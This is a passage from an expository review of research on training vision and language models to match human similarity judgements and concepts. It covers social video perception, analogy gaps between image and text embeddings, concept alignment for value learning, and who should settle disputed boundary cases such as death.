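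The experiment shows that a few million human choices can reorganise a label-free model, but the result is no longer label-free, because the teacher model also passes on what it learned from captions. The teacher also produced the ten million training judgements, so if it groups a sleeping fox with dead ones, its students will learn the same mistake. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context, that similarity judgements may differ between cultures, and that perfect agreement with flawed human judgement may not be desirable.

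### Social scenes in video

Garcia and Isik (2025) applied the same idea to social interactions in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*. They collected 49,484 odd-one-out choices about 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. The 245 participants chose based on what the people in the clips were doing.

Their loss has two parts. For a clip *i*, a clip *j* that people kept with it and the odd one out *k*, the first part is

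$$\max\{0,\ d(i,j) - d(i,k) + 0.2\}$$

where *d* is one minus cosine similarity. It is zero once the odd one out is at least 0.2 further from *i* than *j* is. The second part rewards the correlation between the model's distances and the human ones over 24 clips at a time, which is RSA used as a training signal. Training changed less than 2% of each model's weights.

V-JEPA 2.1, which learned from video without labels, explained 5.8% of the variation in human judgements of 50 new clips. After retraining on human choices, it explained 16.5%, close to the 21.3% maximum set by the consistency of the human data. The best text model, which received only captions of the clips, explained 13.4%. When Garcia and Isik instead retrained V-JEPA 2.1 on similarities between captions, it explained only 12.3%, so the human choices contained information that the captions lacked.

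The clips always show people, so they can't be used to test where a model separates people from other things. A further experiment used animations of geometric shapes that seem to interact. A simple classifier identified the kind of interaction 55% of the time when trained on the original model's embeddings and 81% of the time when trained on the retrained model's, which is about as often as people agree with one another. This is an improvement for understanding social scenes, but a model that represents shapes as people see them may also share the human tendency to attribute minds to things that have none.

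The participants were 19.5 years old on average and came from an American university's research platform. Garcia and Isik warn that the results may not hold in other cultures and that averaging the choices hides differences between individuals.

### Adding language

Captions can also move boundaries, as CLIP's intermediate placement of animal-shaped objects suggests. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) measured how far embeddings of pictures and text still differ. They used analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". An embedding preserves this analogy if subtracting "king" from "queen" and adding "man" gives a point near "woman". For vision models, they averaged the embeddings of several photographs of each concept.

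The test had 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts. In every text model, the right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time. In every vision model the figure was below 45%, though random guessing would give 1.3%. CLIP's image networks did best among the vision models, and its text networks did worst among the text models, probably because training on captions makes its image and text embeddings more similar.

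This comparison favours text, because the analogies come from a list compiled for testing word embeddings. Many concern countries and capitals, and a few photographs can hardly show that Paris is the capital of France. A vision model's low scores on such analogies don't imply that it confuses people with statues.

Gideoni and colleagues argue that the mismatch comes from the information in pictures and text, so larger models won't remove it. They prove that a linear map can turn one set of embeddings into another only if every analogy in the first set also holds in the second. But analogies that hold in text and fail in pictures rule out only a linear map from text to pictures. Systems that attach a vision network to a language model need a map from pictures to text.

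Their second experiment tests that direction. They connected a vision network trained on ImageNet labels to a language model with seven billion parameters, using a set of captioned pictures that excluded certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas. Each network had already learned these concepts separately. The combined system named them in 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when the training set included captioned examples of them.

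The same gap could matter at morally important boundaries. A language model may contain a lot of information about death, and a vision network may represent the posture of a dead animal, but the combined system could still fail to link that posture to death if its training included few captioned pictures of dead animals.

### From concepts to values

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that human-like categories are necessary for learning human values. It cites the labelling of Black people as apes and the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber. According to the paper, the car's software had no concept of someone crossing a road away from a crosswalk. A car could therefore give pedestrians' lives the highest priority and still kill someone it didn't classify as a pedestrian.

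The earlier paper *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) is about the concepts of the person whose values a machine is trying to learn. It studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. In its example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only through a building she doesn't know is unlocked. So she goes to the restaurant, and a program that assumes she knows every route wrongly concludes that she prefers it. Similarly, if a farm worker threw away a living hen, thinking it was dead, a program might conclude that the worker doesn't care about living hens.

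The cost of ignoring the person's concepts has an upper limit:

$$\text{performance gap} \le \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

*T* gives the real probabilities of what follows action *a* in situation *s*, and *T̃* gives the probabilities the person plans with. *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The fraction is 90 times *R*<sub>max</sub> when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 times when it is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding can do great damage in long-term planning. The formula gives only an upper limit on the damage, and the actual damage may be smaller.

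In simulated mazes, a program that inferred both what a person knew and what they wanted identified the person's preference, while one that inferred only what they wanted gave high confidence to the wrong one. The first program's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of 100 human participants, and the second's at 0.76. But these correlations cover only four scenarios, and the programmers had specified which fact the person might have missed. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple model would not be enough outside the laboratory.

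Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether measuring the similarity between actions as people do helps a program learn moral judgements. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, and collected human ratings of each action's morality and of how similar each pair was. The program received a fixed table of similarities from a language model. It tried 25 of the actions over 1,000 steps, receiving a morality rating each time, and then had to choose among the other 25 without further ratings.

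The program predicts the value of a new action from similar actions it has tried. In a simple case with two known actions rated *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + r}$$

where *c* is the new action's similarity to each known one and *r* is the similarity between the known ones. Suppose that people rate kicking a dog and kicking a cat at −30 each, with *r* at 0.5. If kicking a lizard has a similarity of 0.6 to both, the predicted rating is −24. A model that represents lizards as more like plants might put the similarity at 0.1, and the prediction would be only −4.

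The program tended to make better choices among new actions when it used similarities from language models that agreed more closely with humans. This agreement had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the average morality of the chosen actions and −0.69 with the number of immoral ones. The researchers found a correlation in the same direction for eight of nine other qualities, including fairness and honesty, but not for difficulty. The program made about 18 immoral choices in 1,000 steps when it used the human similarities themselves, and about 438 when it used similarities based only on the length of each description.

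Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient. Part of the measured benefit may come from the similarity ratings themselves. People may rate two actions as similar when both are wrong, in which case the ratings would already contain some of the moral judgements the program had to learn. The actions came from a single category of a moral dataset, and none depends on a doubtful boundary. For example, one action is demanding a live chicken from a customer as thanks for a manicure, and judging it doesn't require deciding whether the chicken is alive or is an animal.

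Another objection is that a single number can't represent a person's values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that values form a hierarchy, and that reducing them to one scale discards the relations between them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) points out that a model can reach the same moral verdict as people for different reasons. For example, one person may object to kicking a dog because it hurts the dog, and another because the dog belongs to somebody, so they would disagree about kicking a stray.

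### Rare cases and who decides them

A training signal averaged over ordinary examples does little to correct errors on unusual ones. In the coarse-label study, the network trained on eight classes from CLIP agreed with people more closely than the 1,000-category network did for 82% of objects, but less closely for the other 18%, about 330 objects. The overall score can therefore rise while some boundaries get worse.

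Developers could add boundary cases and give them more weight. If 1,000 sets of three concern boundary cases and ten million concern ordinary ones, the boundary cases contribute about 0.01% of the loss. Counting each of those 1,000 sets 10,000 times would raise their share to half. But one careless answer about a boundary case would then count as much as 10,000 ordinary answers, so it would matter far more who gave the answers and what instructions they received.

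Direct training on chosen cases works, at least for animal-shaped objects. Duyck and colleagues trained one network to group them with animals and another to group them with objects. Because the method works equally well for either answer, it can't help developers choose between them. Someone can check whether a mannequin or a sleeping fox is alive, but people who agree on every medical fact about a patient whose brain has stopped working may still disagree about whether the patient is dead.

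Training on probabilities instead of single answers, as in the similarity experiment, could record such a disagreement. If half the people asked considered the patient dead, the model could learn to represent the case as evenly divided. That would summarize opinion honestly, but a hospital would still need a rule for when to switch off the ventilator. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues note that societies settle difficult questions of value through democratic government and courts, which work out exceptions case by case. A handful of paid annotators doesn't have comparable authority.

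When an embedding already contains the distinction, developers can leave the embedding unchanged and train a separate probe for each purpose, such as searching a photo library or driving a car. If the law or public opinion later changed, they would need to replace only the probe.

### Whether scale or richer data would be enough

One argument that such training will become unnecessary is that models already agree on a lot without it. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that the features shared by very different networks are also the ones that best match the human brain. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these features hardly changes its similarity to the brain. If very different networks learn the same features from the world, more data and larger models might also bring agreement on finer distinctions. Gideoni and colleagues themselves found that larger vision models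 preserve slightly more analogies, and they accept that partial convergence is likely.

When Wynn and colleagues let nine chat models choose among the actions, most made fewer than one immoral choice on average, which the researchers attribute to the models' extensive training on human preferences. Such a model may not need human-like distances between pictures. It could learn from text how people think a sleeping animal or an unconscious patient should be treated, then apply that once it recognises the situation. Richer data, such as video and thermal images, could also help with recognition.

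This reply is persuasive for boundaries that depend on facts a sensor can record. The evidence from shared features is weaker, because fewer than ten features can capture broad divisions, such as animals versus vehicles, but probably not the difference between a person and a waxwork. In the similarity study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learned from text as well as pictures, did only about as well as the better vision models did before their retraining. Newer models may do better, particularly if their training includes many captioned examples of the rare cases.

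More data would not settle a boundary that people or laws disagree about even when the facts are known, as in the case of Jahi McMath.
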